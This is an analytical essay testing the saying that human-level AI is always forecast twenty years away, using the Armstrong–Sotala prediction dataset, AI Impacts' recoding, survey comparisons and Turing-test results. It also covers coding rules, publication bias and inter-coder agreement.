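# The claim that human-level AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away

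## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Human-level AI is a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have published dates for its arrival since the 1950s, and a common saying is that it is always about twenty years away. People use the saying both as a joke about the field and as an argument. If forecasters gave the same answer in 1965 and in 2005, the same answer today would seem to carry little information.

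Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tested the saying using 95 dated predictions in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They treated "always 15 to 25 years away" as a folk theorem, meaning a widely repeated claim that nobody had checked. The saying is harder to check than it looks because it contains three separate claims.

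The claim that human-level AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away depends on three smaller claims. The first is that more predictions put AI fifteen to twenty-five years away than a smooth spread of opinion would. The second is that the typical predicted wait stays the same over the decades, so the predicted date moves a year later each year. The third is that forecasters arrive at the number because of their psychology or incentives, not evidence about AI. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and testing each requires a different kind of data.

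### Early uses of the saying

The joke targets predictions like that of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years", which meant by 1985 (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of AI timelines*). The joke's origin is less clear. An early printed form appears in *Technological Singularity* (1993) by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but acknowledged Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. Platt may well have made the remark earlier, and others may have made it before him. Online discussions of forecasting later named the thirty-year version "Platt's law".

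To avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge added calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That ambiguity makes the joke possible, because writers can repeat a phrase such as "within thirty years" for decades without changing a word. Giving a calendar year prevents this because the year eventually arrives.

The number of years varies between versions of the claim. It is twenty in the popular version and thirty in Vinge's. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a stereotype that any new technology is twenty to thirty years away, and one of his readers remarked that nuclear fusion is always thirty to fifty years off. Armstrong's paper with Sotala uses fifteen to twenty-five. This variation matters when testing the claim, because a researcher who picks the window after looking at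 the data will find a cluster more easily than one who picks it beforehand.

### Definitions

Armstrong and Sotala use "AI" in what they call the old-fashioned sense, to mean a machine capable of human-comparable cognitive performance, and note that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would now be less ambiguous. Forecasters have not all had the same kind of machine in mind, so two who name the same year may be predicting different things. Vinge wrote about something smarter than people. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013, avoided the phrase "human-level" because it provokes resistance, and asked instead about a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

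A timeline prediction is a statement that gives a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Much of what people say about the future of AI gives no such date. Armstrong and Sotala separate timelines from scenarios (if human-level AI is cheap to copy, mass unemployment will follow), from plans (one could build AI by scanning a brain and simulating the scan) and from general statements about the field, which include arguments that AI is impossible. Someone who holds that computers cannot think because they have no bodies has made a prediction without a date. Every test of the saying therefore leaves out the firmest sceptics, because they give no date to count.

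Time to AI is the predicted year of arrival minus the year of the prediction. If a forecaster predicts in 1990 that AI will arrive in 2010, the time to AI is twenty years. If the same forecaster still names 2010 when asked in 2000, the time to AI has fallen to ten years. If the forecaster instead names 2020, the time to AI is still twenty years, because the predicted date has also moved ten years later.

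### Why one histogram cannot settle the matter

The natural first step is to compute the time to AI for every prediction in a collection and plot the results in a single histogram. A tall bar at twenty years would show that predictions cluster there, but it would not be enough to confirm the saying.

An invented example shows the difference. In 1960, four people in each of two countries predict when AI will arrive. Four more in each country do so in 1980, and another four in 2000. The table gives the number of years each person expects it to take.

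| Year of prediction | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10, 20, 20, 40 | 20, 40, 40, 40 |
| 1980 | 10, 20, 20, 40 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| 2000 | 10, 20, 20, 40 | 10, 10, 10, 20 |
| All twelve pooled | three at 10, six at 20, three at 40 | three at 10, six at 20, three at 40 |

The pooled histograms are identical, with half of all predictions at twenty years, but only country A fits the saying. Its median time to AI is twenty years on every occasion, so the median predicted date moves from 1980 to 2000 to 2020. In country B the median time falls from forty years to twenty to ten. Most people there predicted AI for the year 2000, both in 1960 and in 1980, and when 2000 came without AI, most of them moved the date to 2010.

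The typical predicted wait can also stay the same from decade to decade without predictions clustering around any value. If predictions in every decade were spread evenly from five to ninety-five years ahead, the typical wait would always be fifty years, and the typical predicted date would move ten years later each decade.

The two countries differ in the year of prediction, which the pooled histogram leaves out. On a plot of predicted time to AI against that year, predictions that stay a constant distance away form a level line, while predictions of a fixed date form a line that falls by one year per year. Real forecasters could fall anywhere in between, with a predicted date that moves later by less than one year per year.

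At least one person who looked at the actual predictions has defended the fixed-date pattern. This reader of Armstrong's post stretched the post's scatter plot until both axes had the same scale, then drew diagonal lines through the points that shared a target year. The reader thought that the points fell into four or five groups, each with its own theory, the oldest being a "robots by 2000" school. The reader admitted that this was an evening's work in Microsoft Paint, and another commenter objected that groups found by eye in so small a collection would probably not reappear in a new one. The evidence is weak, but the fixed-date pattern is the right rival hypothesis, and a histogram of times to AI cannot rule it out.

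A pooled chart is even more misleading when some years have many more predictions than others. If ten of the twelve predictions in country A had come from the year 2000, the chart would mostly show opinion in 2000. The real collection partly has this problem, since most of its predictions were made close together in time.

Writers who cite the data often infer constant distance directly from the cluster. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the report of their survey, remark that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks, and their footnote points to the 2012 collection. Pooled predictions can cluster around 25 years even if the typical distance has changed over time, so "no matter when" needs separate support. Müller and Bostrom also worded their questions so that readers could compare the answers with older surveys,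 and they suggested repeating the questionnaire later. Asking similar people a similar question at intervals tests constant distance far more directly than pooling whatever predictions happened to be published.

### The claim about causes

Even if predictions did cluster around twenty years away, and that distance stayed constant over time, we still wouldn't know why forecasters behave this way. The saying only implies an answer.

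The usual explanation for the twenty-year figure is incentives. According to Armstrong and Sotala, a forecaster who predicts AI in fifteen to twenty-five years gets credit for working on something that matters soon, but runs no risk of being proved wrong during their current career. In Armstrong's blunter version, the predictor collects the kudos and is "safely retired" by the time AI fails to appear. Ignorance would also explain the figure, and the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Human level AI is always 20 years in the future* (2014) attributes it to that, because most of the forecasters are experts on computers and nobody has comparable expertise on the human mind, which the computers are supposed to match.

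Selection is a different kind of explanation because it doesn't require any individual's thinking to be biased. People who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it in public. AI Impacts, a research group that later reworked the 2012 data, argues in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that voluntary statements probably over-represent people with exciting things to say or strong agendas, while a survey should draw a more even sample. Public statements could therefore cluster around early dates even if the opinions of the whole field did not.

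Evidence could also make predictions cluster, because forecasters who rely on the same trend will reach similar dates. Vinge based his thirty-year forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted an estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. Armstrong and Sotala fairly object that such arguments work only if hardware is all that is missing, which forecasters often don't show. But a forecast based on an incomplete argument may still have nothing to do with the forecaster's career plans. A hardware trend also tends to point to a fixed calendar year, so it would normally produce the pattern of country B.

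Even if forecasts always put human-level AI twenty years away, that alone would not prove the forecasters irrational. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a known amount of work, from "insight", progress that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Suppose AI needs only one insight, which has the same chance p of being found each year. The median wait T then satisfies (1 − p)^T = 1/2, so a p of about 3.4 per cent gives a T of twenty years. A forecaster who believed this in 1960 should have said "twenty years" then, and again in 1980 and 2000, because a year without the insight brings it no closer. Few forecasters have reasoned this way, and several decades of failure should make anyone doubt the 3.4 per cent figure.

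Possible causes of these predictions can be tested by looking for the pattern each would produce. If predicted dates depend on the forecaster's own circumstances, they should vary with age. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that if they depend on hope, people who think AI will be good for society should also expect it sooner. If knowledge of the field has no effect, people who have it should predict much the same dates as everyone else.

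### Two companion claims

Two of these traces became claims in their own right, and researchers tested both on the same collection of predictions.

The Maes-Garreau law, which the magazine editor Kevin Kelly formulated in 2007, is the conjecture that people predict a longed-for technology will arrive at the end of their own lifetime. For AI, the supposed motive is the hope that a sufficiently advanced machine might save the forecaster from death. This motive fits poorly with the incentive explanation, in which forecasters choose dates after their retirement to avoid embarrassment, because a forecaster who hopes to be saved needs the machine to arrive before they die.

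The law also differs from the twenty-year saying for some forecasters. Suppose two people, aged thirty and sixty, both expect to live to eighty. Under the law, the thirty-year-old should predict AI in about fifty years and the sixty-year-old in about twenty, whereas under the saying both should predict twenty. The sixty-year-old's forecast fits both claims, so distinguishing the claims requires forecasts from people of different ages.

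The other companion claim is that experts predict no differently from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had a theoretical reason to suspect this before they looked at any dates. In studies of expert judgement, experts do well when they get quick feedback on their guesses, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may get none in a whole career. If experts and journalists gave the same spread of dates, that would suggest that expertise adds little. It would not be conclusive, because journalists get many of their ideas about AI from experts and could match them by copying. The comparison also depends on sorting the forecasters correctly.

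### The order of the studies

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the predictions for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and Armstrong released the data on LessWrong in August 2012. His paper with Sotala appeared the same year in a conference volume from the University of West Bohemia. A later journal article, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh 2014), only summarised the timeline results and was mostly about five case studies, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. AI Impacts (2015) put an edited version of the collection online on 20 May 2015 and added pages and posts about what the predictions showed in the following weeks. On 17 May 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts published a correction, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016), which reported that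 the paper's comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction that June and observed that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

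## Collecting the predictions

Armstrong writes in *AI timeline prediction data* that the Singularity Institute and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran it, commissioned and paid for the 2012 database. Wang and Potter searched for predictions about AI published since 1950, Sotala sorted what they found, and Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year.

Little is known about the search. Armstrong and Sotala write only that Wang and Potter searched the literature systematically, while AI Impacts describes the result as a collection gathered from the internet. When a reader of *AI timeline predictions* asked Armstrong how the search had worked, he replied only about releasing the raw data. Without search terms or a list of sources, later researchers cannot repeat the search or work out what it missed.

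The claim covers predictions made since the 1950s, but the collection has very few from the first three decades. In the version that AI Impacts edited, 18 of the predictions it sorted by date and profession come from before 2000 and 41 from later (own arithmetic), and only six come from before 1980. An internet search would favour recent texts, though more people were also writing about AI in later years.

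MIRI has since added a note to its *December 2012 Newsletter* warning that the paper's findings rest on a dataset error. The error is the misread expertise column, so it does not affect which predictions are in the database.

### What counted as a prediction

Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as anything that constrains what we expect of the future. This includes conditional claims and philosophical arguments as well as dates, so only 95 of the 257 entries are timeline predictions. The other 162 are scenarios, plans and general statements about the field.

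Armstrong wrote that the 95 predictions "could be construed" as giving timelines, and that very few took the convenient form of a 50 per cent chance by a given year. Some were ranges, some were surveys, and some concerned a child-like or a superintelligent machine. When he presented the work at the 2012 Singularity Summit, in a talk called *How We're Predicting AI*, a questioner asked whether he had filtered the predictions by what people meant by AGI. Armstrong had kept anything "in the vicinity of an AGI" because there was so little data that splitting it into categories would have let him say even less. Some of the spread in the dates may therefore reflect differences in what people were predicting.

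One of the 95 predictions is Armstrong's own. In 2007 he predicted that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted this as a non-expert prediction and said he no longer stood by the date.

### Who speaks up

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) gives several reasons why early dates reach print more often than late ones. People tend to state beliefs that they think others do not hold, which may be why "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". This habit favours surprising dates, whether very early or very late, but other pressures favour only early ones. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book warning about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print it. Optimists about a field are also more likely to join it, so its experts may lean towards early dates even before anyone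 chooses which of their statements to publish.

This kind of selection could by itself produce the saying that AI is always twenty years away. Suppose people's expected dates for AI are spread evenly from 1970 to 2150, and people publish only if they expect AI within the next forty years, and stop once their date passes. The median published date is then 1990 in 1970, 2010 in 1990 and 2030 in 2010. It is always twenty years away, even though nobody has changed their date. Real selection would be less strict, but it still matters whether forecasters volunteered their dates or answered a survey, because a survey would also reach people who expect AI in 2100.

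Collectors can also introduce bias by recording only the people who expect success by a given date. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in conversation. The original database included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. It also had several predictions of exactly seventy years, from a group who had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The number seventy came from the wording of the question, and the database left out everyone who chose the second or third answer, so these entries don't show what the group as a whole believed.

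AI Impacts has tried to correct such entries, but a subtler version of the problem is harder to correct. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others will have no reason to.

### Repeats, surveys and sceptics

Some forecasters appear in the database more than once. Grace found at least two entries each for Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the statistician I. J. Good. When Sotala compared predictions with the forecasters' ages, keeping only one prediction per person cut his sample from about 65 to 46. Counting every entry gives extra weight to people who publish often, who may well be the people who expect AI soon. Repeated predictions are still worth keeping on record, because only they can show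 whether a person moves the date as time passes.

When an entry summarised many expert opinions, Armstrong took the median expert's date and counted it as one prediction, so a poll of dozens of researchers counted as much as one journalist's prediction. This also discarded the spread of answers. A commenter on his post recalled a survey from the 1970s or 1980s in which some experts had put AI more than fifty years away, and suggested splitting surveys into individual answers where the published results allowed it. The commenter was probably thinking of Donald Michie's 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists. *AI Timeline Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2015) reports that more than a third of them expected AI to take more than fifty years.

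This matters because Armstrong had found no prediction in the database from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away. He suspected a different artefact. In the early days of computing, sceptics readily said that AI was impossible, which gives no date to plot. He thought more recent sceptics were more likely to say that it would take a century or two, which can be plotted.

An invented example shows the effect. In 1965, seven people out of ten say that AI is twenty years away and three say that it will never come. In 2005, seven again say twenty years, but the three sceptics now say 150. The mean time to AI in the database rises from 20 years to 59, although the share of sceptics has not changed. The median stays at 20, but it would rise too if sceptics were the majority. The lack of long early predictions is therefore poor evidence that early researchers were uniformly optimistic,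 and the later appearance of long ones is poor evidence that the field became more cautious.

### What AI Impacts changed

AI Impacts removed the summary results of large surveys, duplicate records of the same prediction, and predictions made within ten years of another by the same person. It also removed entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and data that seemed to have been collected with a bias it could not correct. It then added predictions it knew were missing and fixed small typos. The deleted entries remain on the last sheet of its spreadsheet, most of them with an explanation.

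These edits reduced the number of predictions from 95 to 65. AI Impacts also added some, so it must have removed more than thirty. The mean of Armstrong's median estimates moved from 2040 to 2046, while their median stayed at 2030.

The six-year shift in the mean matters less than it seems to, because a few very late dates can move the mean a lot. Replacing one prediction of 2040 with one of 2207 would raise the mean of 65 predictions by about two and a half years (own arithmetic). The steady median is more reassuring, but it measures the calendar year people named, not how far away they thought AI was. AI Impacts did not rerun Armstrong and Sotala's tests on the edited data, partly because many of their findings were matters of judgement, such as whether two charts looked different.

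No amount of editing can recover the people who never published a date. To estimate how much they matter, AI Impacts turned to surveys.

### Public statements compared with surveys

A survey should have less publication bias, because people answer by default, answering takes little effort, and respondents are usually anonymous. They also mostly decide to take part before they see the question about AI. A survey of AI researchers still has the bias from optimists joining the field, because it reaches only people who chose to work on AI.

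AI Impacts compared each of seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar people. Each statement implies an earliest year by which AI is more likely than not, and the statement column in the table below gives the median of those years. Where a survey mixed two kinds of people, the column gives the range between the two groups' medians. "AGI researchers" work directly on general intelligence, and "others" are neither AI researchers nor futurists.

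| Survey | Comparison group | Statements | Survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews, AI researchers | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel interviews, AGI researchers | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
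| Klein | Others and futurists | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50 conference | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates on the order of a decade later than statements do. The four rows with a definite difference average just under ten years (own arithmetic). If that is right, where published statements predict a wait of twenty years, similar people answering a survey would predict about thirty. But AI Impacts called the comparison rough and gave a wider range in its summary, "roughly 0-2 decade", and the rows justify that caution.

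Bainbridge's row contributes most to the average and rests on the weakest evidence. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies, few of whom worked in AI. The comparison group, "others", has only six predictions since 2000, and its median is in doubt. The comparison uses 2062, but another table on the same page gives 2101 for "others" since 2000, and AI Impacts does not explain the discrepancy. With 2101, the Bainbridge respondents' prediction would be sixteen years earlier than the matching statements instead of twenty-three years later, and the average of the four rows would fall from about ten years to zero (own arithmetic).

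The two Kruel rows have a different weakness, which is that they may largely compare people with themselves. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and 2012, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that 27 of them are also in the collection of public statements. Ten of these are AGI researchers and thirteen are other AI researchers. The comparison groups since 2000 contain only 13 and 16 people, so Kruel's interviewees may make up most of both. If so, the eleven-year gap between the two groups of AI researchers mainly shows how far a median can move when a sample gains or loses a few people.

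The overlap could also hide a real difference. Kruel's interviewees gave dates because he asked for them, so a collection full of their answers is a poor sample of what people volunteer. This affects the AGI-09 row too, since it uses the same group of AGI researchers. Public statements may also make people's predictions look later than they are, since someone who says AI will exist by 2060 may think it more likely than not by 2040. Both problems would make the measured gap too small.

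A gap of a decade would hardly show in the three rows marked "in range". The range for the Future of Humanity Institute's survey is 29 years wide. Klein's median answer was a band, 2030 to 2050, and the table uses its last year. The median answer at AI@50 was "more than fifty years", so 2056 is the earliest date it could mean. The questions also differed. AGI-09's was about passing the Turing test, Kruel's was about science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and Bainbridge's was about machines functionally equivalent to the human brain.

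These surveys also don't sample AI researchers evenly. According to a report from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, most such surveys had reached either people who mostly were not AI scientists or enthusiasts for human-level AI. AI Impacts described Klein's survey as one where "a guy with a blog polls his readers". Armstrong and Sotala had also found later dates in survey data than in individual statements, but AI Impacts objected that they were comparing survey answers from 1973 with statements mostly from recent decades.

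The reasons for expecting published predictions to run early are therefore stronger than the estimates of how early they run. The bias could be about a decade, somewhat more, or close to zero.

### Rules for a new database

Anyone building such a collection today can avoid most of these problems at little cost.

1. Publish the search method, including the sources, the search terms and how the list of people was drawn up. The author of *Timelines to transformative AI*, a later collection of forecasts, described starting from well-known names, looking for their predictions and then checking for gaps. That check raised the suspicion that the method favoured people with short timelines, and led the author to seek out the economist Robin Hanson's views.
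2. Copy the original sentence, with its date and its definition of AI, and keep it apart from any year inferred from it. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions* asked how one forecast had acquired the date 2035. The forecast was of a century's progress in a decade, and on the reader's understanding that decade would start only when transformative AI arrived.
3. Record "not by 2050" and "never" as carefully as "by 2050". When taking a median, count "never" as later than every date.
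4. Note whether the person volunteered the prediction or answered a question, and keep the question. If it named a year, the answer may reveal little about any other year.
5. Give each person an identifier and keep every dated statement. Use one statement per person to describe opinion at a given time, and the whole series to see whether that person's date moves.
6. Put surveys in a separate table with their sample sizes, response rates and full spread of answers. Timelines Wiki still gives a 2022 survey of 738 machine-learning researchers one row, next to a row for a single tweet by Elon Musk.
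7. Keep deleted entries, with the reason for each deletion, and release the data so that other people can check the coding.

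## Turning each statement into a date

To test the twenty-year claim, researchers have to assign a year to predictions such as "within thirty years" or "during this century." Armstrong and AI Impacts did this for largely the same statements but used different rules, and their typical dates differ by up to seven years.

### Armstrong's median estimate

Armstrong gave each timeline prediction a single year, which he called its median estimate. Armstrong and Sotala list the rules he followed:

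- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded it down, so "between 2020 and 2045" becomes 2032.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent probability, he took that year.
- If the entry summarised several experts' opinions, he took the date of the median expert.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he took that date without adjusting it.

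For unclear phrases such as "during this century", he read extracts from the source and made a judgement call. He allowed himself only a year the forecaster had named or the midpoint of a range. In *AI timeline predictions* he admitted to "somewhat arbitrary choices and judgement calls". He did all the coding himself, and the paper reports no check by a second person.

These rules do not all measure the same thing. A 50 per cent date is the year by which one forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median expert's date is the year by which half of a group expect AI, whatever odds each member would give. The midpoint of a range is a 50 per cent date only in special cases, such as when the forecaster thinks every year in the range is equally likely and rules out all others.

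Armstrong did not adjust the dates for partial AI or superintelligence because the database had few of either, in about equal numbers. A date for partial AI is probably too early for human-level AI, and a date for superintelligence is probably too late, so the errors may roughly cancel in an average, but individual entries can still end up in the wrong bar of a histogram. The errors would also create a false trend if forecasters wrote mostly about partial AI in one decade and mostly about superintelligence in another.

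### minPY and maxIY

AI Impacts recorded up to two dates for each statement. The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year at which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist.

Both numbers are limits on m, the year by which the forecaster would give even odds of human-level AI. Forecasters usually left m unstated. A minPY of 2060 means that m is 2060 or earlier, and a maxIY of 2040 means that m is 2040 or later. Some statements give both limits and others only one.

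AI Impacts preferred this format because people say many slightly different things about when AI will arrive. The midpoint rule can give dates fifty years apart for "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", although the two speakers probably mean much the same. AI Impacts still thought it was useful to have Armstrong's estimates as an independent reading of the same statements, and that either method could mislead.

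The table applies both sets of rules to four invented statements, all made in 2010.

| Statement | Median estimate | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "Within thirty years" | 2025 as a range, 2040 as a deadline | 2040 | none |
| "Not by 2050" | 2050, or no estimate | none | 2050 |
| "Certainly before 3000" | 2505 as a range, 3000 as a deadline | 3000 | none |

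Only "about 2045" gets the same year throughout. Armstrong's published rules do not cover a denial such as "not by 2050". Recording 2050 as the predicted date would treat a sceptic as expecting AI that year, and omitting the entry would drop the sceptic from the data. Using the maxIY keeps the entry without adding to what the sceptic said.

Both methods have trouble with a statement like "Certainly before 3000." The speaker chose a date so distant that nobody could object to it, and probably expects AI centuries earlier. A minPY of 3000 is correct as a limit, but AI Impacts warns that readers can easily mistake it for the speaker's forecast.

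### How "within thirty years" can become fifteen

If a coder reads "within thirty years" as a range that starts today, the midpoint rule gives a time to AI of fifteen years, which is inside the band of fifteen to twenty-five years and so counts in favour of the saying. If the coder reads it as a deadline, the time to AI is thirty years, which is outside the band. Where the band starts also matters, because Armstrong and Sotala use sixteen to twenty-five years when they count entries, which excludes fifteen.

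Other round numbers have the same problem. "Within N years" becomes N/2 years if read as a range and N years if read as a deadline. Simon's "within twenty years" is therefore in the band only as a deadline, and "within forty years" only as a range. A coder who chose the reading case by case could put "within" twenty, thirty, forty or fifty years inside the band without breaking any of Armstrong's rules. Nothing suggests that he did this on purpose, but we can't tell from the rules which reading he usually chose.

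Vinge's 1993 essay shows how much the date can depend on how a statement is read. His "within thirty years" gives 2023 if read as a deadline, or 2008 if read as a range and reduced to its midpoint. He also gave outer limits of 2005 and 2030, which have their midpoint in 2017. The same essay can thus yield a time to AI of fifteen, twenty-four or thirty years (own arithmetic). Under AI Impacts' definitions, the outer limits give a maxIY of 2005 and a minPY of 2030, at least for the greater-than-human machine he was writing about. Recording both years is less convenient for a histogram than recording one, but it preserves the width of his range.

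Under the minPY, "within" always counts as a deadline, so nobody has to interpret it case by case. This tends to make people seem to expect AI later than they do.

### The effect on the summary dates

AI Impacts published the mean and median year under each coding. The last three rows below use its edited version of the database.

| Coding | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate, original database | 2030 | 2040 |
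| Median estimate, edited database | 2030 | 2046 |
| minPY | 2037 | 2067 |
| maxIY | 2033 | 2067 |

Recoding the statements moved the median by three to seven years, whereas editing the database had not moved it at all.

The median in the maxIY row is three years later than Armstrong's, even though maxIY is a lower limit on the year of even odds. This is probably because the rows cover different sets of statements. "Within thirty years" has a median estimate but no maxIY, so short deadlines of this kind are missing from the maxIY row.

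AI Impacts also gives a median time to AI of thirty years under minPY. This is not strong evidence against the twenty-year claim, because a minPY is an upper limit. If a collection contains many deadlines, its median could be thirty years even if the forecasters expected AI in twenty.

The means are not very informative because a few very late dates dominate them, and AI Impacts calls them "fairly meaningless". Recoding two of 65 predictions from 2037 to 3000 would raise the mean by more than the 21 years between the means of 2046 and 2067 (own arithmetic).

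### Which machine the date refers to

A coder must also decide what the forecaster was predicting. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was for a machine that passes the Turing test. Jürgen Schmidhuber named 2040 for an "Omega point", and Armstrong and Sotala note that it takes a careful reading of his paper to work out what that would be. Simon predicted machines that could do any work a man can do. According to Timelines Wiki, I. J. Good predicted an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000.

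Kurzweil also expected a singularity, a transformation brought about by machines far beyond human ability. AI Impacts summarizes his date for it as "around 2045". His two dates are sixteen years apart but belong to a single view of the future, so a database that records only one will make him look more or less optimistic depending on which it records.

Using limits such as minPY and maxIY is better than leaving the dates for these targets unadjusted. A machine that exceeds people at everything can also match them, so "superintelligence by 2045" implies human-level AI by 2045. Denying that superintelligence will arrive by a certain date does not rule out human-level AI by then. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in an article that AI Impacts summarises that superhuman AI would not bring about a singularity by 2045. Someone could agree with him and still expect human-level AI in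 2040, so his denial alone gives no maxIY for human-level AI. A denial is useful for partial AI, because if even partial AI will not exist by 2045, human-level AI will not either. A prediction of partial AI by 2045, however, sets no deadline for human-level AI.

Whether an old prediction has failed can also depend on its target. Suppose someone in 2005 predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2025. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes an experiment in which interrogators exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which one was the human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA,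 a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that they were not just guessing.

The 2005 prediction came true in its last year if the coder recorded it as "passes a Turing test", but it failed if the coder recorded it as "human-level AI", unless passing for a person in a short chat amounts to having a person's cognitive abilities. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that it does. The peer-reviewed version, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), reports that interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Without the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 only 36 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and intelligence only indirectly.

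Even "passes a Turing test" can refer to different success rates. In 1950 Alan Turing forecast a 30 per cent success rate by 2000, but Armstrong and Sotala cite this elsewhere in their paper simply as the prediction that an AI will pass by 2000. Jones and Bergen require that interrogators do no better than chance, which means a success rate of about 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 without the persona scores above Turing's figure but below theirs. Among participants recruited online, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, reached 27 per cent, only three points below Turing's figure.

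Jones and Bergen note that the test might also be harder to pass if it lasted hours or used expert interrogators. When they repeated it with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 59 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 56 per cent. Rapaport (2026) observes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed and what passing would show. A database that lists "Turing test" as the target should therefore also record which test the forecaster described.

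### What a single year leaves out

Converting a forecaster's stated probability into a single year loses information. AI Futures Project's recent post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs past forecasts by members of the group, which is behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In 2018 one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 30 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. The post converts this, with a "maybe", into a median of 2070. By early 2020 he gave 40 per cent by 2040, which the post converts into a median of about 2050. A rise of ten percentage points in the probability for 2040 thus moved the median about twenty years earlier, and the size of that shift depends on what one assumes about the rest of his distribution.

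Neither of the older methods does better with this example. Armstrong's rules cover a year given a 50 per cent probability but not one given 30 per cent. If a coder took the year Kokotajlo named, the median estimate would be 2040, thirty years earlier than in the group's own reconstruction. Under AI Impacts' definitions, both forecasts correctly give a maxIY of 2040 and no minPY, but this does not show that he changed his mind.

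A median also leaves out the tails. In 2021, Eli Lifland, another member of the group, roughly believed that transformative AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50 per cent chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. Recording only the median, 2060, omits both the chance that it would arrive within fifteen years and the roughly one-in-three chance that it would not arrive this century.

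Even "about 2045" may be ambiguous, because the speaker could mean the most likely year (the mode) or the year by which AI is as likely as not to have arrived (the median). These differ when a forecaster thinks AI might come soon but could also take a very long time. AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with a new median, which made its forecasts appear to have moved more than they had. It conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

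The wording of a question can change the date a forecaster gives. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes a 2016 survey of AI experts and preparatory work for it with online workers. Both groups gave later forecasts when asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when asked for the year at which it reached a given probability. A coder who turns both kinds of answer into a median year will therefore mix dates that differ because of how the question was asked. AI Impacts does not know which form is more reliable.

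### What a second coder would add

When Armstrong released the database, he also published a copy without his median estimates. In the announcement, he asked readers to make their own estimates from that copy, set their criteria in advance, and report the results whether or not they matched his. AI Impacts did not quite do this, because it changed the rules and the set of predictions as well as the person making the estimates. Its work shows that the rules matter, but not how closely two people would agree when applying the same rules.

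Double coding would measure how consistently people turn the statements into dates. Two people code every statement separately under written rules, then compare results. Suppose they sort 90 predictions by whether the time to AI falls between fifteen and twenty-five years. Each puts 30 in that range, and they agree on 80 of the 90. Raw agreement is 8/9, but two people who each picked 30 at random would agree on 5/9 of the predictions on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (8/9 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9) = 0.75.

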